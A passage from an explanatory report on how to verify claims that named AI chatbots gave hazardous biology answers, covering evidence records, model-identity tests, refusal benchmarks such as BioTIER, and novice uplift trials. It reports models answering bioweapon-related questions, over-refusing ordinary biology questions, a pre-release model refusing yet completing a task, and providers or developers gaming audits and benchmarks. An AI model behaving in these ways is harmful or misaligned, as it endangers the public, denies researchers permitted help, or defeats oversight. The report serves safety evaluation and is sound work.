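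| Request identifier | Which exchange the developer should look for in its logs | Outsiders cannot check it, and the developer may have deleted the log or refuse to look |
| Saved API log | The exact request, settings, reply and stated model name | The tester can edit the file, and a reseller can supply a false model name |
| Witnessed repeat | That the system gives such an answer under observation | The system may refuse by chance or may have changed since the first test |
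| Published hash | That a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since | It does not show that an AI model wrote the file |

Share links suit harmless conversations, as in Richter's preprint, but anyone who obtains the link to a dangerous conversation can read it. A request identifier avoids this problem because it is a string of characters that means nothing outside the company. However, the company whose product is in question controls the evidence. A regulator with the power to inspect logs could use the identifier without relying on the company's goodwill.

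The most persuasive evidence for a layperson is a repeat of the test in front of a witness, who should do the typing. A new account is better than the tester's own, which may contain standing instructions that the witness cannot see. The New York Times came close to this when its reporters asked Claude about the microbe that Esvelt had described. Their test confirmed his description of how Claude behaved after Anthropic changed its filters, but it could not show what Claude had told him before the change.

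A cryptographic hash, a short code that a public formula computes from a file, helps with that last problem. The widely used formula SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file changes the code completely. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long transcript from its hash.

Suppose a scientist has a transcript that is too dangerous to publish. She saves it in a file with the identifying record, adds a long string of random characters, and computes the file's hash. She publishes only the hash, somewhere that independently records the date. Three years later, she gives the file to a virologist or a court, who computes its hash again. If the two hashes match, the file is the one she had when she published the hash. The public never has to see the file. Without the random characters, someone could guess a short or predictable text and use the hash to confirm the guess.

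If somebody had published a hash of the transcript before the 2023 White House demonstration, a reporter could now check whether a transcript naming Claude or ChatGPT dated from that time. But a forger can also hash a fake transcript, or publish hashes of several fakes and later reveal whichever one is useful. A hash is therefore most useful when the file also contains a request identifier. The developer's log can then show that the exchange took place, and the hash shows that the tester has not altered the file since publishing the hash.

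### Statistical tests of model identity

Researchers have also looked for ways to identify a model from its output without relying on the company's label. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method in which an outsider collects many answers to the same prompts from two sources and tests whether both sets could plausibly come from the same model. One source might be a copy of an open-weight model that the outsider runs, and the other a company that claims to offer that model.

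The method works by comparing pairs of answers. Two answers match at a position if they have the same character there, so the number of matching positions measures how similar they are. The test then combines three averages:

difference = (average match within source A) + (average match within source B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

If two answers from A match at 12 positions on average, two from B also match at 12, and an answer from A matches one from B at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If A and B were the same model, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from one source, and the difference would be close to zero.

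Chance alone can produce a small difference, so the researcher can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the random ones, the researcher concludes that the sources differ. About 5% of the time, this threshold will lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that two identical sources are different.

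The test can also miss a real change. Gao and colleagues tried it on models that they had altered in known ways, for example by compressing them. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It always detected a switch between models from different families, but it detected a switch between two closely related models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, only 76% of the time. This matters for public warnings because a dispute is more likely to be about two versions of Gemini than about whether Gemini was really Llama.

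Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. At the stricter threshold of 1% they used, they would have expected fewer than one false alarm if all 31 services had matched Meta's versions. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A tester who reported a result from that service under the name "Llama 3" would have named the model correctly, even though it behaved like a different one. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the team did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

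Later work has tried to make the tests cheaper and harder to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could mix answers from the right model with answers from a cheaper one, or recognise test questions and use the right model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to resist such tricks. It checks where a provider's answers rank among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the provider is using the same model, every rank should be equally likely. But the tester needs full access to the trusted copy, which in practice limits the method to open-weight models and excludes GPT-5.5, since nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of it.

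An outsider can still test whether a closed model has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested a single word or word fragment and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible choice. By averaging these probabilities over repeated requests, they could detect a change as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only if the API reveals the probabilities, and a chat window normally shows only text.

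*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) scores a detector by adding its false-alarm rate to its missed-change rate. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 1. On this scale, the 2024 test would score about 0.28 in its median case (0.05 + 0.226). That is useful for monitoring a service, but an accusation against a named company would need repeated tests.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from OpenAI's. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

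None of these tests can establish which model produced a single saved conversation, because they compare a system's overall behaviour across many answers. A difference between ChatGPT's app and OpenAI's API would not prove that the models differed, since the app's hidden instructions could also cause it.

Scientists can test whether a model has changed by comparing its responses to harmless prompts, which is a great advantage for biosecurity. Gao and colleagues mostly asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia. A scientist who gets a dangerous answer through an API could collect a few hundred such continuations on the same day and publish them. Anyone who later tried to repeat the finding could first use them to check whether the model had changed, without seeing the dangerous conversation. This check would probably miss a change to the biology filters alone, because harmless prompts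 would still pass through them.

### The arithmetic of a failed repeat

An attempt to reproduce a hazardous answer may fail by chance, even if the system has not changed. If a chatbot gives such an answer to a question 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, a developer that asks ten times has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of seeing only refusals, although the tester's report was true.

If a model refuses ten times in ten attempts, its true answer rate could still be as high as about 26%. At that rate, ten straight refusals would happen only about 5% of the time (0.74^10), which is the usual cut-off for 95% confidence. After n straight refusals, the highest plausible answer rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

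| Attempts, all refused | Chance of this if the system answers 5% of the time | Highest answer rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

A developer needs 59 refusals in a row to claim with 95% confidence that a system answers less than 5% of the time, and 299 to claim that it answers less than 1% of the time. At the same confidence level, GPT-5's 20 refusals in NBC's test are compatible with any answer rate up to about 14%.

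A tester who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer from a system that answers 5% of the time. A transcript of that answer alone would not show the other attempts, so the record should include them.

A developer who fails to reproduce a tester's result has not necessarily refuted it, because the same system can give different results by chance. Suppose the tester gets three answers in ten attempts and the developer gets none in ten. If the three answers fell at random among the 20 attempts, all three would land in the tester's half about 10.5% of the time. That is too often to conclude that the two were using different systems.

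These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and does not affect the next one. Real products can break both assumptions by remembering earlier chats or sending accounts to different models. In the Canadian audit, Steel and colleagues ran most of their tests three times, and in 27% of cases the repeats disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded. Part of this variation came from the AI attacker, which wrote new messages each time. But three attempts are too few to reveal rare answers. A system that answers 5% of the time would refuse all three times in about 86% of cases.

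Google's reply to a 2026 child-safety test shows why the number of attempts matters. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The nonprofit reported that the AI answers missed signs of suicidal thinking and gave instructions for making deepfakes. A Google spokesperson said the company could not recreate or verify the findings. Axios noted that AI search can respond differently to the same question, and Common Sense Media considers this part of the danger.

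Axios does not report how many times Google tried to reproduce the findings, on what dates, or whether it used accounts set up for children. Without those details, Google's failure to reproduce the findings is weak evidence against them. If an answer appears 5% of the time, ten attempts at the same search would often all miss it. Researchers who run thousands of searches will also find some very rare answers, which are the hardest for a developer to reproduce. But Google's failure does not support Common Sense Media either, since Google would also fail to reproduce answers that researchers had misread or recorded wrongly.

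Google also objected that the searches were contrived and did not reflect how people use its product. This objection concerns how often real users would see such answers, and it could be right even if Google had reproduced all of them. Common Sense Media receives funding from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which both have an interest in Google's competitors, though it says its funders have no role in testing or scoring.

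Common Sense Media reported that both of Google's AI search features had recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. This finding depends much less on repetition, because a single authenticated answer would prove that this had happened and later correct answers could not disprove it.

For the other findings, Google could have looked up the original answers instead of repeating the searches, if it had kept the logs and the researchers had supplied times and account details. If the logs contained no such answers, saying so would be a much stronger denial than saying it could not recreate them, and an independent auditor could check the claim.

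## Tests that put the same questions to many named models

Google and Common Sense Media were in effect arguing about two different sets of searches. A benchmark avoids much of that problem because the tester puts a fixed set of questions to many models in the same way, several times each. Anyone who has the questions can repeat the test later and compare the results. In July 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published *BioTIER*, a benchmark for hazardous biology, and named all 52 models it had tested, from 10 developers.

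### How a reply becomes a score

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review. SecureBio thinks no ordinary user should get an answer to 249 of them, because the knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research with both medical value and potential for misuse. Models should refuse to answer these for the public but could answer them for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are legitimate, although 60 are deliberately borderline, touching on subjects such as vaccines or the history of arms control.

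A model should therefore refuse 398 of the questions and answer 144. SecureBio put each question to each model ten times, collecting 5,420 replies per model. It sent every question through developer interfaces as a single message, with no follow-up, web search or jailbreak.

If a filter blocked the exchange, the reply counts as a refusal. If the model produced text, three small AI models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judge it by majority vote. They look only for the specific information requested. A reply counts as an answer if it supplies that information, even with warnings, and as a refusal if it offers only generalities. Under this rule, ChatGPT's warnings to Kevin Esvelt would not have made its reply a refusal, because it went on to model the spread of pollen. The three judges agreed on about 96% of the replies.

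When a reply is empty, the judges read the model's written reasoning, if the interface reveals it. If there is none, the reply counts as a refusal. A technical fault could therefore be mistaken for a refusal, although the software retries failed requests.

A model's refusal rate is its average over the 3,980 replies to questions it should refuse. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the rate supports only the weakest kind of warning, that the system answered. SecureBio calls its result an upper bound on the information a user could get. That is reasonable for questions asked plainly and in English, but a jailbreak or a longer conversation might get more from the same model.

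### The range of refusal rates and the cost of refusing

The 52 refusal rates range from 5.6% to 96.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. A model's developer is a poor predictor of its refusal rate. Eight Claude models refused more than 90% of the hazardous questions, but two others refused 41% and 28%. SecureBio says this is because Anthropic reserves its strongest protections for its most capable models.

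Strict models can also refuse legitimate questions. Most models answered over 98% of these, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%. It refused 33 of the 144 at least seven times out of ten. SecureBio stresses that such refusals cluster around borderline subjects, and 23 of the 33 questions did concern them. The other ten were about ordinary biology, including protein engineering and stem cells. That is roughly one in eight of the ordinary questions, enough for a working biologist to notice.

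A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on refusal rate alone. *RefusalBench*, a separate comparison of 18 models on biological research questions, argues that the rate misranks models for this reason. It uses Youden's J, which here is the share of dangerous questions refused minus the share of legitimate questions refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

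SecureBio's figures give a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous questions and 23.7% of the legitimate ones, so it scores 0.964 − 0.237 = 0.727. In May, Grok 4.20 refused only 80.2% of the hazardous questions but between 2.2% and 4.7% of the legitimate ones, so it scores higher than Claude, between 0.755 and 0.780.

However, J gives blocking a student's homework question the same weight as answering a question about causing a pandemic. Few people would weigh them equally. SecureBio publishes both rates, so readers can choose their own weights.

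A model's results can also differ between tests. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, on 61 routine research tasks and 46 "red-team" tasks that concealed a hazard. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, agents that were simply asked to do the work refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks. Most of these refusals came from filters on the developer interface. GPT-5.5 had answered at least 98% of SecureBio's legitimate questions, but in this test the filters alone stopped it on 40% of routine tasks.

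Developers publicize results when their models do well. xAI advertised that its Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks, which concealed a hazard, and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model had passed 50% on both. By these figures, Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about four in ten of the red-team tasks.

### Moving from one model to another

SecureBio also calculated how many hazardous questions a user could get answered by taking each refused question to another model. It counted a question as answered if a model refused it at most six times in ten attempts. By this standard, one permissive model answered 379 of the 398 questions, or 95.2%. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, and the other 46 models added none, leaving ten questions that every model refused.

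Claude Sonnet 4.6's 96.4% refusal rate therefore protects the public less than it seems to, since a user it refuses can use another model. The permissive models are mostly older, smaller or open-weight, and their answers may be worse, but that may not remain true for long. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a post announcing the benchmark, SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones. No open-weight model in the test refused even half of the hazardous questions.

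SecureBio repeated the exercise with leading closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the models answered about 60% of the hazardous questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the other models had not.

These results suggest that naming a model adds little risk by itself, since an attacker would not need many attempts to find a permissive one. They also suggest that a developer's fix to its own model after a warning has limited benefit, because a competitor's model may still answer the same question.

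### The repeat of 2 July 2026

The 60% figure comes from a second run on 2 July, when SecureBio asked those four models the same questions and graded their replies the same way.

| Model | First run | Hazardous questions refused, first run | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% |
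| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Each percentage is based on nearly 4,000 replies, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the three large changes. The model names were the same in both runs, even for Gemini, which SecureBio had recorded by its dated label, the February 2026 preview.

At least for Gemini, most of the change seems to have happened outside the model. None of its refusals in May came from a filter on the developer interface, but nearly all of those in July did. Google could have added such a filter without changing the model. *RefusalBench* reaches a related conclusion about Anthropic's models. The same reason code appeared on 99.8% of their strict refusals, which suggests a common filter on the access route more than separate decisions by each model. Some of the refusals that a table lists under a model's name may therefore come from a filter in front of the model.

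The four models' answers to legitimate questions changed by about two percentage points at most. Someone who tested only harmless prompts would probably have concluded that nothing had changed.

In mid-May, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more than half of SecureBio's hazardous questions. By July it answered about a quarter, so repeating a warning based on the May result would have been unfair to Google. A reassurance about Grok 4.20 would also have been out of date, because it refused four in five questions in May but only about two in three by July. GPT-5.5 went from answering a third to answering nearly half. Gemini had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in May and the second highest seven weeks later.

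An outdated reassurance is a more serious error than an outdated warning, because a developer has a strong reason to correct an old warning about its product, but nobody has much reason to recheck a model that passed.

In April, the unnamed report in The New York Times described Google's latest model as worse than its rivals at refusing high-risk questions. SecureBio's May figures agree with that for these four models, but the figures from its repeat in July fit better with Google's assurance that its newest models would refuse. Both the report and Google's assurance could have been honest descriptions of the same product at different times, although the questions were probably not the same. SecureBio's results from two dates cannot show whether publicity contributed to the change.

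SecureBio tested the other 48 models only once, between 6 April and 24 June. Scores for three of the four models it retested changed by 12 points or more, so the scores for the other 48 are also best treated as historical.

SecureBio's post also wrongly attributes a drop on the hazardous questions to "GPT-5.5 Pro", whereas *BioTIER* attributes it to GPT-5.5. The paper's list of test dates shows that SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 on 11 May and again on 2 July, but ran GPT-5.5 Pro only once, on 12 May, so it could not have measured a drop for that model. The post also describes Gemini's improvement as "almost 30%", but the increase was 28 percentage points, or about 62% over the May figure.

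Careful evaluators made this small slip while describing their own data. A journalist who relied on the post would still have accused the wrong model, and no one outside SecureBio could have noticed the error without the table of dates.

### Naming the models and hiding the topic

David Relman withheld the names of both the chatbot and the pathogen. *BioTIER* names every model but identifies the subject on which the models did worst only by a code. That subject made up 42% to 45% of the hazardous questions that the four strictest models answered. Of the 52 models, 36 answered every question about it, and even the strictest answered half.

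SecureBio withheld the name of the topic for safety. A malicious reader who knew the topic could ask almost any chatbot about it, while one who knows only a model's refusal rate still has to think of a question. A scientist who got a dangerous answer on this topic from Gemini, for example, and named only Gemini would be giving a true warning but would mislead readers into thinking that its competitors were safer.

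Because the questions are secret, outsiders cannot tell what it means when nearly every model from every developer answers the same ones. The developers may all have overlooked the same danger, or SecureBio may have set a stricter standard than they did, in which case some of the questions may be less dangerous than it believes. The scores would look the same either way. SecureBio developed its classification with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others, but these collaborators are not independent checkers.

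AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can ask SecureBio for the questions, and organisations with a record in AI safety can ask for the data. A developer can therefore check its own score, but journalists and the public have to take it on trust. The paper prints a few sample questions, which show the style but are too few to test the classification.

Access is also restricted because a developer could train a model to refuse these particular questions and earn a good score without making it any safer. The restriction does not rule this out, because developers can get the questions too. SecureBio has kept some questions back to detect it.

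SecureBio names the models it tested but not all of its funders. Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving paid for the work, and "several AI firms" helped cover development costs. SecureBio states that its funders had no part in the questions or the analysis and did not see the manuscript before submission. That is a good safeguard, but because the test compares AI firms by name, readers would reasonably want to know which of them contributed.

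### Refusal and capability

A model that refuses few questions may still lack the knowledge to answer them correctly, so SecureBio uses other tests to measure knowledge. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025. According to SecureBio's report on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, the test has 322 questions about practical virology, some with images, and focuses on troubleshooting experiments. The questions cover methods that someone could misuse but exclude openly hazardous material.

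The usual format requires a model to pick out every correct statement in a list, which is much harder than choosing a single answer. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model used the single-answer format, in which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that when SecureBio tested the two models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

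In April 2026 the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had yet recorded. It beat every human specialist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Specialists usually answered only some of the questions, often in their own field. The test involves no laboratory work, so the result is far from showing that a novice with GPT-5.5 could do a virologist's job.

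Refusals can badly distort capability scores. On a related SecureBio test about pathogens of particular concern, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Claude Opus 4 would score below 10% if refusals counted as wrong answers, but would have one of the highest scores if they were left out. That higher score would be based on fewer than one in ten of the questions, and those may have been the easier ones.

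Evaluators therefore prefer to measure capability with the safeguards off. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week, with the biology filters on the developer interface disabled. This suited the virology test but not the refusal test, which needs the filters on. GPT-5.5 refused fewer hazardous questions than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion. A published capability or refusal score is hard to interpret if the report does not state whether the filters were on.

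A model can also both refuse and help with the same request, which two separate scores can obscure. The pre-release GPT-5.5 sometimes refused and then supplied part of what the tester had asked for. In some runs of one task, it refused but kept using its tools and completed the task.

Someone deciding how much a warning matters needs both kinds of score for the same model. SecureBio now publishes both on a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies, all tested with identical settings. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk questions and answered 99% of safe ones. SecureBio notes that the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk questions.

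### What developers' own reports disclose

Developers also publish capability results in their system cards. After consulting 23 experts, some from AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting these results, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its 28 criteria so far cover only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. Two of the people who proposed it work at SecureBio, whose virology test appears in many of these system cards.

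To help readers understand what a named result refers to, a report should give the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions and the number of runs. It should include a sample question and the scores of human experts. It should also state what result would have changed the developer's mind about the risk, and whether the developer decided this in advance. All of this has to appear in the report itself, so that readers don't have to search the original paper for the human scores.

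McCaslin and colleagues also let a developer leave out details that pose an information hazard without losing credit, if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. SecureBio could do the same for its hidden topic by having an institute read the questions and state publicly whether it agrees that they are dangerous.

The standard grades only the reporting, so a developer could describe a poor test thoroughly and score well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

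Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped write the standard, applied it to three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing. Of the 23 criteria they compared, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and no report met the other seven. No report included a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

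Each report also left out things that another had included. Google gave margins of error for its virology score but no human comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. The best-documented test in Google's report fully or partly met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI's and 11 of 23 for Anthropic's. The companies could easily fill such gaps, since they already had most of the information or could copy it from the benchmark's paper.

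These reports are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a similar grading of the 2026 system cards, so it is uncertain how far those cards comply. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but they had examined only three documents. STREAM also does not cover refusal tests. For those, SecureBio's researchers cite a June 2026 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI for a common way to evaluate biological safeguards.

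*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a score for a model called Beam on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. It states that Beam took only those questions, warns against treating the score as a result for the whole test, and adds that experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. That is more than Google disclosed in 2025. However, the report gives the full test as 279 questions, 172 of which need images, while SecureBio counts 322. The test may exist in more than one version, as some of its questions had already changed in 2025. Beam's score on the 107 text questions is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the whole test, even though both are called results on the "Virology Capabilities Test".

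## Trials with volunteers and records of real use

GPT-5.5 took the Virology Capabilities Test by itself, so its score doesn't measure whether a person would get further with its help. To test this, researchers have to give AI models to some volunteers and not to others, then compare their results. Two such trials appeared in February 2026, and one found no clear benefit while the other found a large one.

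### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind a chatbot.) They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without any teaching on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is harmless.

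The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't suggest that the models hindered people, but it is only weak evidence that they didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. They calculated afterwards that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the number who succeed divided by the number who fail).

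The models looked more useful on individual tasks. When growing human cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that result is less reliable because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group.

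Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues then added a statistical analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 14 could do it with models, but the true figure could plausibly be between 7 and 26.

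Both groups of volunteers rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, volunteers who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, so the developers had an indirect say in a trial of their own products. However, the researchers kept control of the design and registered their main measure before the trial began. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from, which would have made it hard for anyone to bias the result.

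### A trial at the computer

In the second trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 volunteers eight sets of difficult biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten volunteers from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with models and without. The other 47, who had studied science and could program, worked only with models or only without them, usually on a single long task.

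Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval an odds ratio, and their accuracies fit that label better. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18%. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16 times, it would have reached about 21%. It is safer to describe the novices as roughly three and a half times as accurate with models, which is still a large effect.

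On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts working without models, with up to half an hour per question, scored 22.2%. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

The models made no clear difference on one long virology task, for which everyone received the key scientific paper in advance. People without models scored 58% and people with them 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models help most with finding the right source, and that handing out the paper removed that step.

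They also drew a conclusion about safeguards that their data only partly support. According to their abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, the same 89.6% simply did not indicate any difficulty, and the researchers had used AI tools to sort the participants' written responses. A participant who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it.

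### Why the results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Five tasks in a laboratory | Eight sets of problems at a computer |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Models | Any from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Several, including some from the same developers |
| Success without models | 6.6% finished the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
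| Success with models | 5.2% finished the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |

The type of work is a more likely explanation than the models, because both trials used much the same ones, from around the middle of 2025. A novice at a computer can copy a model's correct answer without understanding it, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out a correct instruction, notice when something has gone wrong and ask a useful question about it. The models also made more mistakes on some laboratory tasks than on others. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task.

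The trials also counted success differently. Volunteers in the laboratory had to complete three tasks, one of which they could not start until they had finished another, so a single failure could make the whole attempt fail. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps and found the model group ahead at 21 of them, which they would have missed if they had counted only the volunteers who finished.

The laboratory trial offers evidence for both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected novices to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. That supports Brent and McKelvey's argument that safety assessments overrate this barrier. But only nine of the 153 volunteers finished all three core tasks, and they worked in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. Those facts better fit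 Gustavo Palacios's doubts about amateurs.

Neither trial establishes how much a current model would help a novice, because the volunteers had no model as good as GPT-5.5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Both trials also studied novices, although Palacios and Jens Kuhn were more worried about experienced biologists.

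### Which model gets the credit

Both papers name the models that volunteers could use, but neither can show how much any one of them helped. In the laboratory trial, people could switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models, or use several at once, so the estimate of 1.42 applies to the models as a group. A headline saying that ChatGPT had, or hadn't, helped novices in the laboratory would go beyond the evidence.

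Looking up which model each volunteer used most would not solve the problem, because the volunteers chose their own models. If people turned to Claude only after Gemini had failed, Claude would get the hardest questions and look worse than it was. Researchers would have to assign each volunteer to one model at random, which would need a much larger trial. Dividing the 77 people among three developers would leave about 26 in each group, and at a success rate of 5%, only one or two people per group would finish.

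The set of models also changed during the trial. GPT-5 became available to the volunteers six weeks after the start, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The paper calls GPT-5 "ChatGPT-5", a mixed label like "ChatGPT-4o". In the computer trial, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of the participants used it. Zhang and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on their results, but with so few users they could easily have missed a real effect.

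The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for hazardous requests. That was sensible for measuring what the models could contribute, but the public versions might have refused some of the same questions.

RAND had done the reverse two years earlier. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan an imaginary biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two models, which the study identified only by letters. Compared with plans made using the internet alone, plans made with one model scored slightly lower and plans made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers tested the models separately, so they could have attributed an effect to one of them, but readers would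 not have known which company's model it was. Some participants also had requests refused, so the scores partly reflected the safeguards of products that nobody outside the study can identify.

The RAND study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models date from 2023. The trial that reported separate results for each model did not name the models, and the trials that named their models reported only combined results. So far, none of these trials supports the claim that a particular named product makes a novice more dangerous.

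### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and weapons

Volunteers in a trial have no wish to hurt anyone, so evidence about people who might comes mostly from the conversations that developers store. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that it had given detailed answers.

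The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other developers. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the passage about accuracy, which cites people familiar with the matter as saying that experts in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". The passage does not name the experts or give the number of accurate exchanges, and it is unclear whether the experts were working for OpenAI. The New York Times named at least some of its outside experts, whereas here the reporter heard the experts' judgement from insiders.

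Later summaries lost more of the original. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary, states that the experts found some of the users' questions extremely precise, which is a different finding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that includes the entry *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). The entry's summary, written by an AI system, dropped the word "some" and attributed the accurate instructions to "AI chatbots, including ChatGPT". But Mediafax does not say how Claude, Gemini and Grok replied, only that users had asked them similar questions.

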